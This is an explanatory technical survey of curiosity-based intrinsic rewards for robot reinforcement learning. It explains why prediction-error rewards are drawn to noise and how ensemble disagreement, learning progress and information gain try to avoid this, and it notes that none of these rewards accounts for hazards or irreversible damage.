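# Curiosity rewards that ignore noise: ensemble disagreement, learning progress and information gain in robots

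## Prediction-error curiosity and its attraction to noise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The designer usually ties the reward to a task. For example, a robot arm might receive one point when it has put a cup on a shelf, and nothing before that. An arm that starts out moving at random may never get the cup onto the shelf, and then it has no reward to learn from.

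One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own model or experience, independently of any task. Many systems add it to the task's own ("extrinsic") reward, with a weight that sets how much exploring counts. Others let the robot explore with only the intrinsic reward before it is given a task. "Curiosity" is the usual name for intrinsic rewards that depend on what the agent cannot yet predict.

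### Prediction error as a reward

The simplest such reward needs a forward model, a learned model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. After each step the robot compares the prediction with what its sensors report. The reward is the size of the mistake:

rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − xₜ₊₁‖²

Here xₜ is the observation at time t, aₜ is the action, and f is the forward model. Suppose a robot predicts that a wooden block will slide 10 cm when pushed, but it slides 14 cm. The error is 4 and the reward is 16. After some practice, the model predicts 13.8 cm for the same push, and the reward drops to 0.04. The robot can then get more reward by pushing an object it has not pushed before.

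Prediction-error curiosity goes back to *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991). The controller received reinforcement whenever the world model's expectations and reality disagreed. Because the model also learned from the disagreement, the reinforcement faded and the controller turned to things the model still predicted badly. This loss of interest is the "boredom" in the title. The scheme assumes that the model will improve wherever its error is high, an assumption Schmidhuber later called optimistic in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006).

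*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, random outcomes, a model that lacks necessary information or is too simple for the task, and a training procedure that fails to find the best model available. Only the first makes error a useful guide to where a robot should go next, but the robot receives a single number that combines all four.

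Camera images make the mixture worse, since much of what changes in an image has nothing to do with the robot. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict where each leaf goes, so an agent that predicts pixels stays curious about the leaves indefinitely, although they don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues wanted a reward that ignored such things but still covered whatever the agent controls, as well as things it doesn't control that can affect it, such as a vehicle with another driver.

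Their method trains an inverse model alongside the forward model. The inverse model receives two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. An encoder, φ, first compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, and training shapes that list so that it helps to identify the action. Leaves do not help, so the encoder has no incentive to represent them. The forward model then predicts the compressed list instead of the image:

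rₜ = (η/2) ‖f(φ(xₜ), aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

where η is a scaling factor. This version revived interest in prediction error as a reward. It has a cost, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out: the features may omit important parts of the scene that the agent cannot immediately affect. For a robot arm, one such part might be a person's hand reaching into the workspace.

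### The noisy TV and the remote control

A television showing static is the standard example of how prediction-error curiosity fails. Every frame is new and none helps to predict the next, so an agent rewarded for the error of its forward model has a reason to keep watching indefinitely. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "noisy TV problem" and "stochastic trap" as two names for this problem. The problem is as old as the reward, and Schmidhuber (1991) warned in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that in a non-deterministic environment the controller would concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable.

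More training does not help, and a little algebra shows why. A model that outputs probabilities can take as its reward the "surprisal" of what happened, −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to it. (Squared error is the special case of a bell-shaped distribution with fixed width, up to constants.) If p is the true distribution of outcomes, the average surprisal splits in two:

E[−log q] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

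The entropy H(p) measures how random the outcome is, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. Experience can shrink the divergence to zero but does not change the entropy. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that even with infinite experience the reward converges to the entropy, when it should converge to zero.

For example, a robot might be rewarded by its squared error in predicting coin tosses, with heads scored as 1 and tails as 0. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.25 on every toss, no matter how many the robot has seen. Unfamiliar blocks and drawers may give larger rewards at first, but those rewards fall as the robot learns, so the coin becomes more attractive by comparison.

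Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) describe a harder variant as a thought experiment in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*. An agent looking for a goal in a maze carries a remote that switches a television to a random picture. Each press has an unpredictable result, so the agent can reward itself immediately, anywhere, without searching the maze. They call this "couch-potato" behaviour. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish state noise, where the television is already on, from action-triggered noise, where the agent turns it on.

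The inverse-dynamics features of 2017 protect against the first kind of noise but do little against the second. Static that plays regardless of what the agent does does not help identify the agent's action, so the encoder can leave it out. Once the agent has a remote, a change of picture is the best evidence that it pressed the button. Training therefore pushes the encoder to represent the picture, but the forward model still cannot predict which picture comes next. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) acknowledge this failure in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*; Pathak was also the lead author of the earlier method.

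The remote-control case, in which the agent's own actions produce the noise, is probably the ordinary one for robots. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta name three sources of randomness in a robot's experience: noisy observations, noise in carrying out an action (a slip, for instance), and actions whose outcome is itself random, such as flipping a coin. A manipulator meets the last two whenever it grips, pushes or drops something.

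The trap doesn't require true randomness either. The same paper describes an arm playing with a bunch of keys. Each key obeys ordinary mechanics, but predicting where all of them will end up is so difficult that the error stays high, and the arm may go on shaking the keys and ignore every other object on the table. More generally, Burda and colleagues note in their large-scale study that a poor learning algorithm, too limited a class of models, or a partial view of the scene can produce the same effect as a random world.

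Several groups have kept prediction error and tried to take the noise out of it:

- Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, train the network to predict how variable each outcome will be as well as the outcome, and subtract the predicted variability from the reward.
- Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, changes the question. A network learns to reproduce the output of a second, fixed network on the current observation, and that answer is never random.
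- Jarrett and colleagues ask how well the agent can account for an outcome afterwards. Someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can infer that the die showed something else, and more bets would teach that person nothing about the game.
- Savinov and colleagues give a bonus only for observations that lie many steps away from those in memory. A new channel is always one step away.

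None of these settled the matter. In 2025 Hou and colleagues still described robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

### Noise and ignorance

All of these repairs rely on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, or irreducible noise, is randomness in outcomes that no amount of data removes, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and can be removed by collecting more. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure of both answers but can look up only the second in a dictionary.

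For a robot, the equivalent of the coin might be a worn gripper that lets a smooth bottle slip on about one lift in five, with nothing in the camera image to show which lift it will be. After a thousand lifts, the robot can estimate the slip rate accurately but still cannot predict whether the bottle will slip on the next one. The equivalent of the Swahili word might be a sealed tin that the robot has never touched. The tin could be empty or full, so the robot's forward model cannot reliably predict how it will move until the robot has lifted it once.

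Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe the curious agent's difficulty in statistical terms. Expected squared error is the sum of noise, bias (how far the model is off on average) and variance (how much its predictions depend on the particular data it received). A curious agent should look for high variance, because that is the part more experience can remove, but it observes only the sum.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress that the distinction between noise and learnable error depends on the setting, including what the learner can observe. If the worn gripper had a touch sensor that could detect a film of oil on the bottle, the robot could learn to predict some of the slipping that had been noise before. Whether an error is unlearnable therefore depends on the robot's sensors and model.

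The phrase "more data removes it" also needs a qualification. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data the learner can collect. In Young's construction, a hidden bit determines the outcome in one situation but has no influence in another, and all the training data come from the second. A million more examples from the second situation leave the learner exactly as unsure about the bit, while a single example from the first reveals it. A robot that only looks at a drinking glass has a similar problem. Another thousand pictures may not show how hard it can squeeze the glass without breaking it, and the robot might have to break the glass to find out.

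### Hazards and irreversible states

In what follows, a hazard is an interaction that may damage the robot, an object or a person, and an irreversible state is one from which the agent cannot return by its own actions. The two can occur separately or together. An arm that scuffs the table has done some damage but can carry on as before, while a ball that rolls under a cabinet is unharmed but the arm cannot get it back. Smashing a glass causes damage that the arm cannot undo. Some papers call an irreversible state a "trap", which can be confused with a stochastic trap such as a noisy television. A robot can leave the television at any time, but its reward gives it no incentive to do so.

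Prediction-error curiosity contains no term for either. Schmidhuber acknowledged this in 2006. He counted pain, such as from bumping into a wall, as external reward, assumed that building a world model is good, and explicitly declined to worry that "curiosity may kill the cat". He initially focused on the case where external reward is zero, which also excludes pain.

Work on video games could largely ignore the risk of physical damage. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so the agent treats death as one more transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring". Their paper on random network distillation defends a similar choice with the example of Alice, a player who attempts a risky manoeuvre to reach a secret room. If she fails, the main consequence is that she has to play through the opening again. An agent that treated a game over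 as the end of all future reward might become "overly risk averse". This argument is fair for games, but a robot that snaps a finger joint cannot start again undamaged.

*Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) comes closer to the problem. It proposes a curiosity reward for states that a simple reference policy (a fixed rule for choosing actions) has difficulty reaching. It cautions that the reward is likely to be less applicable where a task takes the agent through irreversible trajectories, but it does not add a safeguard.

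### Learnable is not the same as harmless

An interaction can be harmful or harmless whether or not a robot can learn to predict it, and all four combinations occur on an ordinary tabletop.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Learnable** | Pushing an unfamiliar wooden block to find out how far it slides | Squeezing thin glasses to find out what force breaks them |
| **Unlearnable** | Rolling dice out of a cup | Spinning a loose kitchen knife near a person, with no way to predict where the blade will point |

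Prediction-error curiosity rewards the robot for exploring the block and the glasses only while they are new, but it keeps rewarding it for the dice and the knife. Three alternative rewards are meant to make the robot lose interest in the dice and the knife too. Ensemble disagreement rewards variance among the predictions of several forward models trained on the same experience. Learning progress rewards a recent fall in a model's error. Information gain rewards observations according to how far they shift the agent's beliefs about how the world works.

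Breaking glasses, by contrast, is informative, and a reward for learnable things will keep favouring it until the model can predict the breaking force, however many glasses that takes. Perhaps a household robot ought to know how much force a glass can bear, but someone has to decide how many glasses that knowledge is worth, and none of the three rewards includes such a limit.

Their designers were working on a different problem, so this is not an oversight. In the second of the 1991 papers, Schmidhuber argued that a curious system should not waste effort exploring what its model already predicts well or where the model is unlikely to improve. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta built their disagreement reward to cope with randomness and to need fewer trials on a real robot. Both aims concern the difference between the rows of the table, not the columns.

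Evidence about these rewards therefore needs to show both whether the reward ignores noise and whether it keeps a robot away from hazardous or irreversible interactions. An experiment with a noisy television and nothing breakable tests only the first. It cannot show whether ignoring noise makes the robot safer or more dangerous, since a robot that stops spinning the knife has more time to handle the glasses, which it could break.

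## How the three alternative rewards are computed

A robot exploring with any of these rewards repeatedly acts, stores its sensor readings from before and after the action, and trains one or more forward models on the stored experience. The rewards differ in what the robot calculates from these models.

### Ensemble disagreement

Pathak and colleagues took the idea for their 2019 reward from active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that a person should label for it. In one classic method, query by committee, the program trains several classifiers and asks about the examples on which they give different answers. For a robot, forward models replace the classifiers, and the robot gets its answers by acting. The procedure has four steps:

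1. The designer sets up several forward models with the same structure but different random starting weights. Pathak and colleagues used five.
2. After each stretch of exploration, the robot draws a separate random sample of its stored experience for each model. It samples with replacement, so the same push may turn up twice in one model's sample and not at all in another's. Statisticians call this bootstrapping.
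3. Each model trains on its own sample to predict the next observation.
4. For any observation and action, the robot collects one prediction from each model and uses the variance of these predictions as its reward.

As a formula:

rₜ = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(xₜ, aₜ) − f̄(xₜ, aₜ)‖²

K is the number of models, fₖ is the k-th model and f̄ is the average of the K predictions. Suppose five models predict that a push will move a wooden block 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 cm. The average is 14 and the reward is 8. After some practice they might predict 13.7, 13.8, 13.8, 13.8 and 13.9 cm, and the reward drops to 0.004.

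The reward has to use the variance of the predictions, not of the errors. If one model predicts that the block will move 10 cm, another predicts 18 cm and it moves 14 cm, both are off by 4 cm even though they disagree by 8 cm. Pathak and colleagues also tried rewarding the variance of the errors, which did significantly worse.

The argument for rewarding disagreement is that the models come to agree even when the outcome is random. For example, the worn gripper drops a smooth bottle on one lift in five. Suppose the bottle ends up 30 cm above the table if the grip holds and at 0 cm if it slips. A model that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average, 24 cm, even though the bottle never ends up there. Given enough lifts, all five models approach 24 cm and their disagreement approaches zero, but the squared prediction error still averages 144 cm² (36 when the grip holds and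 576 when it slips).

### Planning for disagreement

The disagreement formula does not include the next observation, xₜ₊₁, so a robot can calculate the reward for an action it has not taken. It has to act before it can calculate its prediction error.

Disagreement is computed entirely from the robot's own networks, so the robot can calculate its derivative with respect to the action, for instance how much the reward would rise if a push were slightly further to the left. The robot can use this derivative to improve its policy, the network that picks its actions, more directly than it could with a reward that depends on how the world responds. With that kind of reward, the robot observes only the reward for each push it tries, and reinforcement learning has to work out from many such results which changes to the push would help. Pathak and colleagues alternate between holding the policy fixed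 while they train the models to predict better, and holding the models fixed while they adjust the policy towards actions on which the models disagree. To look several steps ahead, the robot would have to feed each prediction back in as the next input. They demonstrated the method only over short horizons, because long chains of predictions from images remained hard to learn.

Disagreement can also be used for planning. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) calls most earlier methods "reactive": the agent comes across something new by accident, gets a bonus and then learns to return. By then the novelty may have worn off, and the agent has to unlearn the habit. An "active" agent uses its models to look for sequences of actions that should lead to disagreement. This difference also matters near hazards. A reactive robot has to bump into a wine glass before it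 is drawn to the glass, but a robot that plans for disagreement may head straight for a glass it has never touched.

The best-known planner of this kind is Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. It works inside a world model, a learned simulator that compresses camera images into a short internal state and predicts how that state changes with each action. The agent starts with data from a few random episodes and then repeats four steps:

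1. It trains the world model on everything collected so far.
2. It trains an ensemble of five small networks to predict, from the internal state and the action, the compressed features of the next image.
3. It trains an exploration policy on imagined sequences in the world model, with the ensemble's disagreement as the reward. A second network estimates how much disagreement lies beyond the end of each sequence.
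4. It runs the policy in the real environment and adds the results to its data.

After exploration, the designer supplies a task reward, and the agent can learn the task inside the same world model with little or no further practice in the real environment. The ensemble adds little computation because its members are small and predict compressed features instead of whole images.

Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022), in *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, keep the disagreement reward but do not train an exploration policy. Instead, their planner searches through possible action sequences at every step and carries out the first action of the best one.

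Plan2Explore scores each step of an imagined sequence separately, which leads to double counting. Suppose the models disagree about whether a sealed tin is full. A plan to lift the tin three times gets the full reward for each lift, although the first lift would settle the matter. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, correct for this with a reward that has, in simplified notation, the form

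rₜ = log(Dₜ + dσ² − Rₜ)

Dₜ is the ensemble's disagreement at step t, and Rₜ is the part of that disagreement that earlier steps in the same plan already account for. The middle term is the noise variance σ² times d, the number of predicted quantities. For the second lift of the tin, Rₜ cancels most of Dₜ, and the reward falls close to a constant minimum. The noise term also makes small disagreements count for less, so the agent concentrates on those that clearly exceed the noise in its data.

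### Learning progress

A learning-progress reward compares a model with an earlier version of itself. If the error has fallen, the robot is learning something, and if the error is high but steady, there may be nothing to learn. The idea dates from Schmidhuber's work in 1991. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write its one-step form as

rₜ = e(xₜ, aₜ | θₜ) − e(xₜ, aₜ | θₜ₊₁)

where e is the prediction error, θₜ is the model before it trains on the latest transition, and θₜ₊₁ is the model afterwards. Both errors refer to the same observed outcome, so the robot needs to act only once.

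Testing the model on the outcome it has just trained on can keep rewarding noise. Suppose a model predicts a coin flip with a single number, m, and moves m a fraction α of the way towards each result y. The error falls from |y − m| to (1 − α)|y − m|, so the reward is α|y − m|, which is the prediction error multiplied by α. Bhaskara and Wang expect the one-step reward for noise to fade as training proceeds, but in this example it fades only if α shrinks.

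Another option is to compare the current model with a much older one. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses one such method, γ-progress, which keeps a lagged copy of the forward model. At each update, the copy's weights move 1% of the way towards the current model's.

Hou and colleagues keep no old model. Their method uses two networks, a forward model that predicts the next observation and an error model that predicts how wrong the previous version of the forward model would have been. It works as follows:

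1. The robot acts and calculates the logarithm of the forward model's mean squared error, εₜ.
2. It stores the transition in one memory and the observation, action and εₜ in a second memory of fixed size, from which the oldest entries drop out.
3. It receives the reward rₜ = g(xₜ, aₜ) − εₜ, where g is the error model. Until the second memory is full, the reward is zero.
4. After every N steps, it trains the forward model on the stored transitions and the error model on the stored errors.

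When the error model is trained, all the stored errors come from before the forward model's latest update. The error model therefore learns how large the error used to be in each situation, and the reward is the expected old error minus the actual new one, both on a log scale. For a block whose squared error has fallen from 16 to 4, the reward is log 16 − log 4, or about 1.39. Because of the logarithm, a fall from 0.16 to 0.04 gives the same reward.

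The worn gripper shows how the method handles noise. Once the forward model has settled on 24 cm, the logarithm of the squared error is 3.58 when the grip holds and 6.36 when the bottle slips, and a well-trained error model predicts the average, 4.14. The robot then earns about +0.55 for each successful lift and −2.22 for each slip. With four successes for every slip, these rewards average zero, so the robot gains nothing overall by continuing to lift the bottle.

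Hou and colleagues also connect this reward to information gain, written IG. Their theorem considers a range of possible models, with a prior belief about which of them is right, and compares their average log error with that of the model that best fits the new data. It establishes that

r ≥ IG / c

where c is a positive constant, equal to half the number of observations in the Gaussian case. The proof combines two facts. The best-fitting model explains the data at least as well as the models that remain plausible do on average, and the prior average of the log-likelihood cannot exceed the logarithm of the average likelihood. Under a further condition, that models with different errors give the data different likelihoods, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

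The inequality guarantees that the robot has learned little when the reward is small, but the robot may also have learned little when the reward is large. Hou and colleagues describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, which is a stronger claim than a one-sided bound supports. The algorithm also differs from the theorem, which averages over many possible models, whereas the error model averages the recent errors of a single one.

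The analysis also assumes Gaussian noise, meaning that each observation equals the model's prediction plus a random, bell-shaped error that has the same spread everywhere and is independent from one step to the next. A bottle that either stays in the gripper or falls to the table violates this assumption, because its possible heights form two separate clusters. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say how well the theorems hold without the assumption, and they rely on experiments instead.

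Bhaskara and Wang's reward compares the current error with future error instead of past error, by subtracting a second network's estimate of the error that will remain when training is over. This network, the critic, trains on the remaining error after each update of the forward model and generalizes across similar situations. They expect the critic to learn faster than the forward model because it only has to learn how hard an outcome is to predict, not the outcome itself. If the estimate were always zero, the reward would reduce to prediction-error curiosity.

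All of these methods track the error of a forward model. Some robots instead track their success rate at goals they set themselves (competence progress), which does not require predicting every observation.

### Information gain

Information gain begins with a belief, a probability distribution over the ways the world might work. Each new observation changes the belief by Bayes' rule, and the reward is the KL divergence from the old belief to the new one:

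IG = KL( p(θ | D, new observation) ‖ p(θ | D) )

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the world, or for the weights of a model that describes it, and D is the data so far. Suppose a robot thinks a sealed tin is equally likely to be full or empty, then lifts it and finds it full. The probability of "full" rises from 0.5 to 1, so the information gain is log(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats. (A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.) Lifting the tin again earns the robot no reward, because the probability is already 1.

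Before it acts, the robot does not know what it will observe, but it can calculate the average information gain over the outcomes it considers possible. Shyam and colleagues show that this expected gain equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the predictions of all plausible models, with each model weighted by its probability. The divergence is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

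For example, if one model is certain that a coin will land heads and another is certain of tails, their average prediction is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each model's own prediction has zero entropy, so the expected gain is 0.69 nats. If both models predict 50/50, the average prediction and its entropy are the same, but each model's own prediction also has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the expected gain is zero.

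Shyam and colleagues represent the plausible models with a bootstrapped ensemble. When the models' predictions are bell-shaped curves, the entropy of their average prediction has no simple formula, so for continuous observations they use a related measure of entropy that has one. *Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2024) applies the same principle to robots that handle objects.

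A neural network may have millions of weights, and the exact belief over all of them is out of reach. VIME, the method that Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) present in *VIME*, approximates it with a Bayesian neural network. Each weight in such a network has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value, and the standard deviation expresses how uncertain the agent is about that weight. After each transition, the agent estimates how the means and standard deviations would change if it learned from that transition, using one step scaled to the curvature of the problem. It then adds up the divergence over all weights. For one weight, this is

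½ [ (σ₂/σ₁)² + 2 log(σ₁/σ₂) + (μ₂ − μ₁)²/σ₁² − 1 ]

where μ₁ and σ₁ describe the old belief and μ₂ and σ₂ the new one. If an observation moves the mean from 0 to 0.5 and reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.8, that weight contributes about 0.17 nats.

Houthooft and colleagues divide the total by the typical divergence in recent trajectories and add the result to the task reward, with a weight that sets how strongly the agent explores. The division keeps the bonus from simply fading to zero as the agent learns. They argue that the differences between bonuses disappear instead, so the agent has no reason to prefer one place to another.

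VIME needs the next observation, so unlike disagreement, it can score an action only after the agent takes it. It is also closely related to learning progress. Houthooft and colleagues consider rewarding an agent for compression improvement, which is how much more briefly its updated model can describe its past experience than the old model could. If the agent's approximation of its belief were perfect, this reward would equal VIME's KL divergence with the two beliefs swapped. They noticed no significant difference between the two versions in their experiments.

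For systems with few variables, a Gaussian process can take the place of the neural network. This statistical model gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every input, and the standard deviation shrinks near inputs for which it has data. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, prove that when the noise is Gaussian, the information gain from a sequence of steps is at most

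½ Σₜ Σⱼ log( 1 + sⱼ²(xₜ, aₜ) / σ² )

where sⱼ² is the model's epistemic variance for the j-th predicted quantity and σ² is the variance of the noise. Their algorithm, OPAX, plans to make this bound as large as possible. Planning with only the model's average prediction can mislead the robot if that prediction is biased, so OPAX considers every outcome within the model's error bars and plans for the most informative one. For Gaussian-process dynamics, the epistemic uncertainty provably converges to zero. The aim is an accurate model of everything the robot can reach, including any states in which it damages something.

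*MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) uses the bound in ordinary reinforcement learning. Many algorithms use Boltzmann exploration, which chooses actions at random but favours those with a high expected reward. MaxInfoRL also favours actions with a high expected information gain, which it estimates from an ensemble of forward models. It gives this bonus a separate weight and adjusts that weight automatically during training. The agent uses the forward models only to calculate the bonus, not to plan its task.

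### When disagreement approximates information gain

The bound shows how disagreement and information gain are related. Ensemble variance estimates s², the numerator of the fraction, but disagreement leaves out the noise in the denominator.

Suppose the models' predictions have a standard deviation of 2 cm in each of two situations, so the disagreement reward is 4 in both. In the first, the noise also has a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the expected information gain is ½ log 2, or 0.35 nats. In the second, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the expected gain is only 0.02 nats, because a single noisy outcome is weak evidence about which model is right.

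Sekar and colleagues derive Plan2Explore's reward from expected information gain, which they write as total uncertainty minus noise, as in the coin calculation above. They assume that the noise is the same everywhere, so it does not depend on what the robot does, and only the total uncertainty matters. The total uncertainty is largest when the models' predictions lie far apart, and they use the variance of the predictions as a convenient measure of that distance.

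Variance is therefore a good substitute for information gain if the ensemble fairly represents the models still consistent with the data and the noise is roughly equal in all situations. When disagreement is also small compared with the noise, variance and information gain are almost proportional, since log(1 + x) is close to x for small x.

The number of models also limits the estimated information gain. Joseph and colleagues point out that if a robot is uncertain only about which of M models is right, it can gain at most log M of information. For five models that is about 1.6 nats, which one observation might use up. The estimated gain for later steps in the plan would then be zero, however much the robot still had to learn about the world.

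### A worked example with a coin

The following example is invented. A robot watches flips of a fair coin but does not know that the coin is fair. Its belief about the probability of heads is a Beta distribution, a standard choice for unknown probabilities. It starts with Beta(1, 1), which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. After 49 heads and 49 tails, the belief becomes Beta(50, 50), which is concentrated near 0.5.

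| Expected reward for the next toss | Before any toss | After 98 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Disagreement | 0.083 | 0.0025 |
| Learning progress | 0.028 | 0.000025 |
| Information gain (nats) | 0.193 | 0.005 |

The squared error stays at 0.25, as it did for the coin tosses described earlier. The other rows work as follows:

- Disagreement is the variance of the probability of heads under the robot's belief. This is an idealised ensemble with infinitely many models, one for each plausible coin. A real bootstrapped ensemble in which every model averaged its own sample of the 98 tosses would have a variance of about 0.25/98, or 0.0026.
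- Learning progress is the expected fall in squared error on the following toss. If the first toss is heads, the prediction moves to 2/3, and by the robot's new belief the expected error becomes 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.222. After 98 tosses, one more moves the prediction only from 0.5 to about 0.505.
- Information gain is the average KL divergence between the belief after the toss and the belief before it. The Gaussian formula gives 0.203 and 0.005 nats here, so it is a fair approximation even for a coin.

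All three alternatives give less and less reward for the coin. Disagreement falls by a factor of about 34, information gain by about 39, and learning progress by more than a thousand. Learning progress falls the most because its expected value in this example equals the square of the disagreement divided by 0.25.

These are the robot's expectations, and its measurements can differ a lot from them. The coin is fair, so the initial prediction of 0.5 was already perfect. The first toss moves the prediction to 1/3 or 2/3, which raises the true expected error from 0.25 to 0.278. A robot that measured its progress on many fresh tosses would find that its predictions had become worse, even though it was right to update its belief.

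### Where the estimates go wrong

In the coin example, the robot's belief is exact and its world is simple. With neural networks and real objects, each reward depends on an estimate that can be wrong.

The models in an ensemble may all make the same mistake. Suppose every drawer a robot has pulled has opened, and the next one looks the same but is locked. All five models predict that it will open, so their disagreement is close to zero and the robot has little reason to try it. Even if the robot pulls the drawer, the wrong prediction adds no reward, because the formula does not include the outcome. The reward for pulling it rises only if further training makes the models' predictions differ.

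Ratzlaff, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Generative Modeling for Efficient Exploration*, argue that different starting weights and bootstrapped samples do not necessarily approximate the belief given by Bayes' rule well. They train a network that turns random numbers into the weights of a complete forward model. The robot can then draw any number of models, and training moves the whole collection towards that belief.

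Small ensembles are another problem. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) used 32 models for the ensemble methods it tested, and its alternative significantly outperformed the method of Shyam and colleagues when the ensembles were smaller. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network, imitates an ensemble with less computation. Pathak and colleagues found that it did not work as well as separate models and suggest that it may not capture uncertainty properly.

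The same reward formula can also send a robot to different places depending on how its models represent the world. Sancaktar and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks that represent each object separately. In a simulated playground, the object-based networks disagreed mainly around the objects after 25 rounds of training. The ordinary networks needed more than 100 rounds to produce useful estimates, and they also disagreed strongly at the walls.

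Disagreement may also take a long time to fade. For a model that simply averages past outcomes, the variance among bootstrapped copies is roughly the noise variance divided by the number of trials. With the worn gripper, whose noise variance is 144, the reward is still about 1.4 after 100 lifts and reaches 0.04 only after about 3,600. During this time, the noisy bottle may earn more reward than a quieter object that the robot could still learn about. Hou and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier noise-resistant methods in general, which they say eventually escape the noise but often waste many samples first.

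Information gain has an advantage here if the robot knows how large the noise is, because the expected gain after n lifts is about ½ log(1 + 1/n) whatever the size of the noise. After 100 lifts it is 0.005 nats, as with the coin. The advantage disappears if the robot misjudges the size of the noise. If its model uses a variance of 1 cm² when the true value is 144 cm², each slip counts as strong evidence about the average height, and the measured gain after 100 lifts is about 0.7 nats instead of 0.005.

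Other weaknesses in the belief can have similar effects. VIME treats all the network's weights as independent of one another, although they generally are not, and estimates each update with a single step. OPAX's guarantee requires that, with high probability, the true outcome lies within the model's error bars everywhere and at all times. If the error bars are too narrow, the robot may stop exploring before it has learned what it needs. Sukhija and colleagues note that Gaussian processes meet this condition for a broad class of functions, whereas neural networks often need a separate correction. Gaussian processes, however, are hard to use with camera images.

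Learning progress does not require a belief, but it is the difference between two noisy error measurements. In the coin example, the expected progress after 98 tosses is 0.000025. If the robot trains on one more toss and measures its progress on another, its error rises or falls by about 0.005, which is 200 times the expected progress. Hou and colleagues therefore use an error model. They prove that if the robot compares the new error with that of one particular old model, the measured progress can be negative even though the robot has gained information. Averaging over similar situations reduces the problem, but the error model needs its own data before its averages are reliable.

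A lack of measured progress is also ambiguous. The model may have learned all there is to know, there may be nothing to learn, or the model may need far more practice before it starts to improve. In the third case, a robot that receives no reward can move on too early.

### Outcomes that are too hard to learn

The bunch of keys combines several of these difficulties. Its movements are predictable in principle, but perhaps not by the robot's model. Pathak and colleagues expect the disagreement reward to work here because they treat movements that are hard to predict much like random ones. After enough shakes, every model should come to predict the average position of the keys, and the reward should disappear.

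Whether this happens depends on how the models fail. Models that are too simple to follow the individual keys may all learn the same average. But flexible networks may each fit their own sample of past shakes and continue to make different predictions about the next one. Disagreement then stays high, and the robot keeps shaking the keys. Sancaktar and colleagues expect disagreement to shrink with more data if the models have enough capacity.

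Learning progress avoids the noise problem more directly, since the reward is zero when the model does not improve. Bhaskara and Wang's method goes further by subtracting whatever error the critic expects to remain, whether it comes from noise or from the model's limits. They regard this as an efficient use of a limited model, but the robot may abandon something that a larger model, or one with more practice, could have learned.

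How long information gain keeps rewarding the robot for shaking the keys depends on what the robot is uncertain about. If it knew the laws of mechanics and lacked only the weight and shape of each key, it might learn most of what it needed from a few shakes. Its predictions could still be poor, because small differences in the starting positions that the camera cannot see would lead to large differences later. The robot would correctly treat these as noise, and the reward would fall. A neural network that starts without any knowledge of mechanics has much more to learn from the same shakes, so they may stay informative for a long time.

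## What theory says about hazards and irreversible outcomes

Theory offers two opposing arguments about how a curious robot will behave near a hazard. One is that a reward without a cost term gives the robot no reason to avoid harm. The other is that a robot rewarded for learning has a reason to stay intact, because it can't learn once it is broken. Each argument holds for some robots, depending mainly on how far ahead the robot plans, whether the harm is to the robot or to others, and which harms its model treats as possible.

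### Equal rewards for harmless and harmful pushes

Suppose a robot can push either a wooden block or a wine glass, both near the edge of a table. It has never touched either, so its belief about the probability that a push sends the object over the edge is uniform, as it was for the coin before the first toss. The expected information gain is 0.193 nats for each object, compared with 0.005 nats for the familiar coin. Information gain therefore gives the robot a strong reason to leave the coin alone, but no reason to prefer the block to the glass.

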